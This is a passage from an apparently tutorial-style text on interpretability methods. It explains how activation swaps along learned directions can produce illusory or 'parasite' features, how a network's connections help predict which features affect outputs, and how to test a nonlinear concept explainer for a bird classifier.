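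Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied swaps along one direction v of length 1. If a and b are the activation vectors for the two inputs, and s(a) and s(b) are their scores along v, the new vector is

b + (s(a) − s(b))v

Suppose later layers use only the second of two neurons, and the two inputs give a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Only the first neuron differs between the inputs, and it has no effect on the output. If v is (0.71, 0.71), the scores are 0.71 and −0.71, and replacing b's score with a's gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The output changes because the second neuron is now active, although it is 0 for both inputs. Swapping along either neuron alone would not have changed the output.

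Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Using DAS, they found a direction among the neurons of layer 8 along which swapping values reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Swapping all of those neurons didn't reduce the preference at all, which is a warning sign because the direction is only one part of what they contain. When the researchers kept only the part of the direction that can affect later components, the reduction was 13.5%.

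They don't conclude that such swaps are useless. In the residual stream, the running sum of earlier layers' outputs, DAS found a direction along which swaps flipped 75% of the model's answers, compared with 4% for the direction in the neurons. Further experiments supported the view that the model uses the residual-stream direction.

Wu and colleagues replied that a direction can be faithful even if later layers ignore part of it (summarised in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the inputs in the two-neuron case had given (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Later layers would still ignore the first neuron, but the direction (0.71, 0.71) would describe a real difference that the second neuron passes on. This fits the earlier point that the direction a layer uses to write a feature need not be the best one for reading it. An ignored component therefore doesn't prove that a direction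 is an illusion. We also have to check whether the part that later layers read differs between ordinary inputs.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem. A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Unlike in Makelov and colleagues' example, the network may use both directions, but not together. For example, an alignment map can make a language model appear to follow the false rule that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are", although no competent English model follows this rule.

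Suppose the model says "is" when the score along a number direction is below −2 and "are" when it is above 2, and all these sentences score between −4 and −3. Sentences about men score between −6 and −5 along a gender direction, and sentences about women score between 5 and 6. An invertible linear map can make a swap add 0.8 times the difference in gender scores to the number score. Swapping from a woman's sentence into a man's then raises the number score by at least 8, to 4 or more, and the model says "are". Swapping between two men's sentences changes the number score by at most 0.8, to at most −2.2, which is still below −2, so the model still says "is".

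The researchers prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever the two groups are far enough apart and each is compact enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates was enough to make gender control the verb in Pythia 1B.

More worryingly, swaps can also mislead when the proposed algorithm is plausible. People carry a one when adding 27 and 64, but not when adding 18 and 11. If Llama 3.1 8B stores a "carry" variable, swapping its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations can't find this variable reliably, but the slightly more flexible map worked well. However, removing the two-dimensional space that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This alone isn't conclusive, because models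 can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Stronger evidence is that the same type of map could use the carry to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy, which no sensible method of addition would do. The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps a nonlinear one, but the successful swaps aren't evidence for it.

Testing on held-out inputs doesn't reliably expose parasite features. In another experiment, the researchers trained a map to link entertainment with positive reviews and food with negative ones, whatever adjectives the review contained. On new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the chosen verdict over the other by 37 on average. A comparison with a random network might not help either, since a random network may have no direction that reliably changes the verdict.

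Mapping the two-dimensional space was more useful. The researchers moved activation vectors to points throughout it and recorded the output. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the sentences differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other.

### Which concepts change behaviour

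The network's connections can also help predict which concepts affect its behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two dictionary entries that both seemed to mean "green". Both were active when a model read "What is the color of grass?" and promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

The researchers then looked at which entries in later layers each of the two entries was most strongly connected to, taking into account how often they were active together. The entry that affected the answer was connected to others for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to entries for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours, so the researchers also asked for the hex value of green. Suppressing this second entry changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF,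 the code for blue.

Anthropic repeated the comparison on ten groups of three to five similar entries, only one of which affected the answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the entries in each group, and its score was the position of the right one, from 0 for first to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each entry most, and 0.381 when also given the later connections. Adding the words that each entry promoted improved this to 0.355. The gain is modest, the sample is small, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Still, it shows why a good label isn't enough, because two entries can respond to the same word and have different roles in the network.

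### Testing a nonlinear five-concept code

Researchers could in principle use interventions to choose between sets of concepts that give the same score, like the pairs in the earlier algebra. With an explainer like the bird one, they would first need a rule for turning a changed concept back into an activation vector. Five concept values don't determine 4,096 activations, so many vectors give the same five values. Suppose a concept is the product of two neurons with values 2 and 3. We could double the concept by changing them to 4 and 3 or to 2 and 6, but a later neuron that takes input from only the first would respond differently to the two changes. The choice of rule also mattered when researchers steered with edited descriptions and with region centres.

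Researchers should fix this rule, along with the encoder and decoder, before they try any swaps. The lookup table in the theorem works because we can choose the map to fit the swaps, and DAS trains its map on the results of swaps. A decoder trained only on ordinary photographs isn't fitted to the swaps, so a correct prediction from it would be much stronger evidence for the concepts.

The predictions also need to cover more than one score. For one photograph of a goldfinch, the explainer attributed 15.2 points of the goldfinch score to a concept that people interpreted as the red forehead. If researchers replaced the concept's value with one that contributes nothing, the classifier's own goldfinch score should fall by 15.2, and the encoder's values for the other four concepts should stay the same. But changing a parasite feature could also lower the score by 15.2. If the concept really is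 a red forehead, the same change should also affect the scores of other species that have one, but not unrelated scores.

Finally, the altered vectors should resemble ones that real photographs produce, and the predictions should hold for birds and backgrounds absent from the explainer's training data. The researchers should also run the procedure on a classifier with random weights and on a deliberately false explanation, such as one in which the forehead concept controls the score for a bird with no red. If the false explanation passes as easily as the proposed one, the test can't show that the network uses the five concepts.
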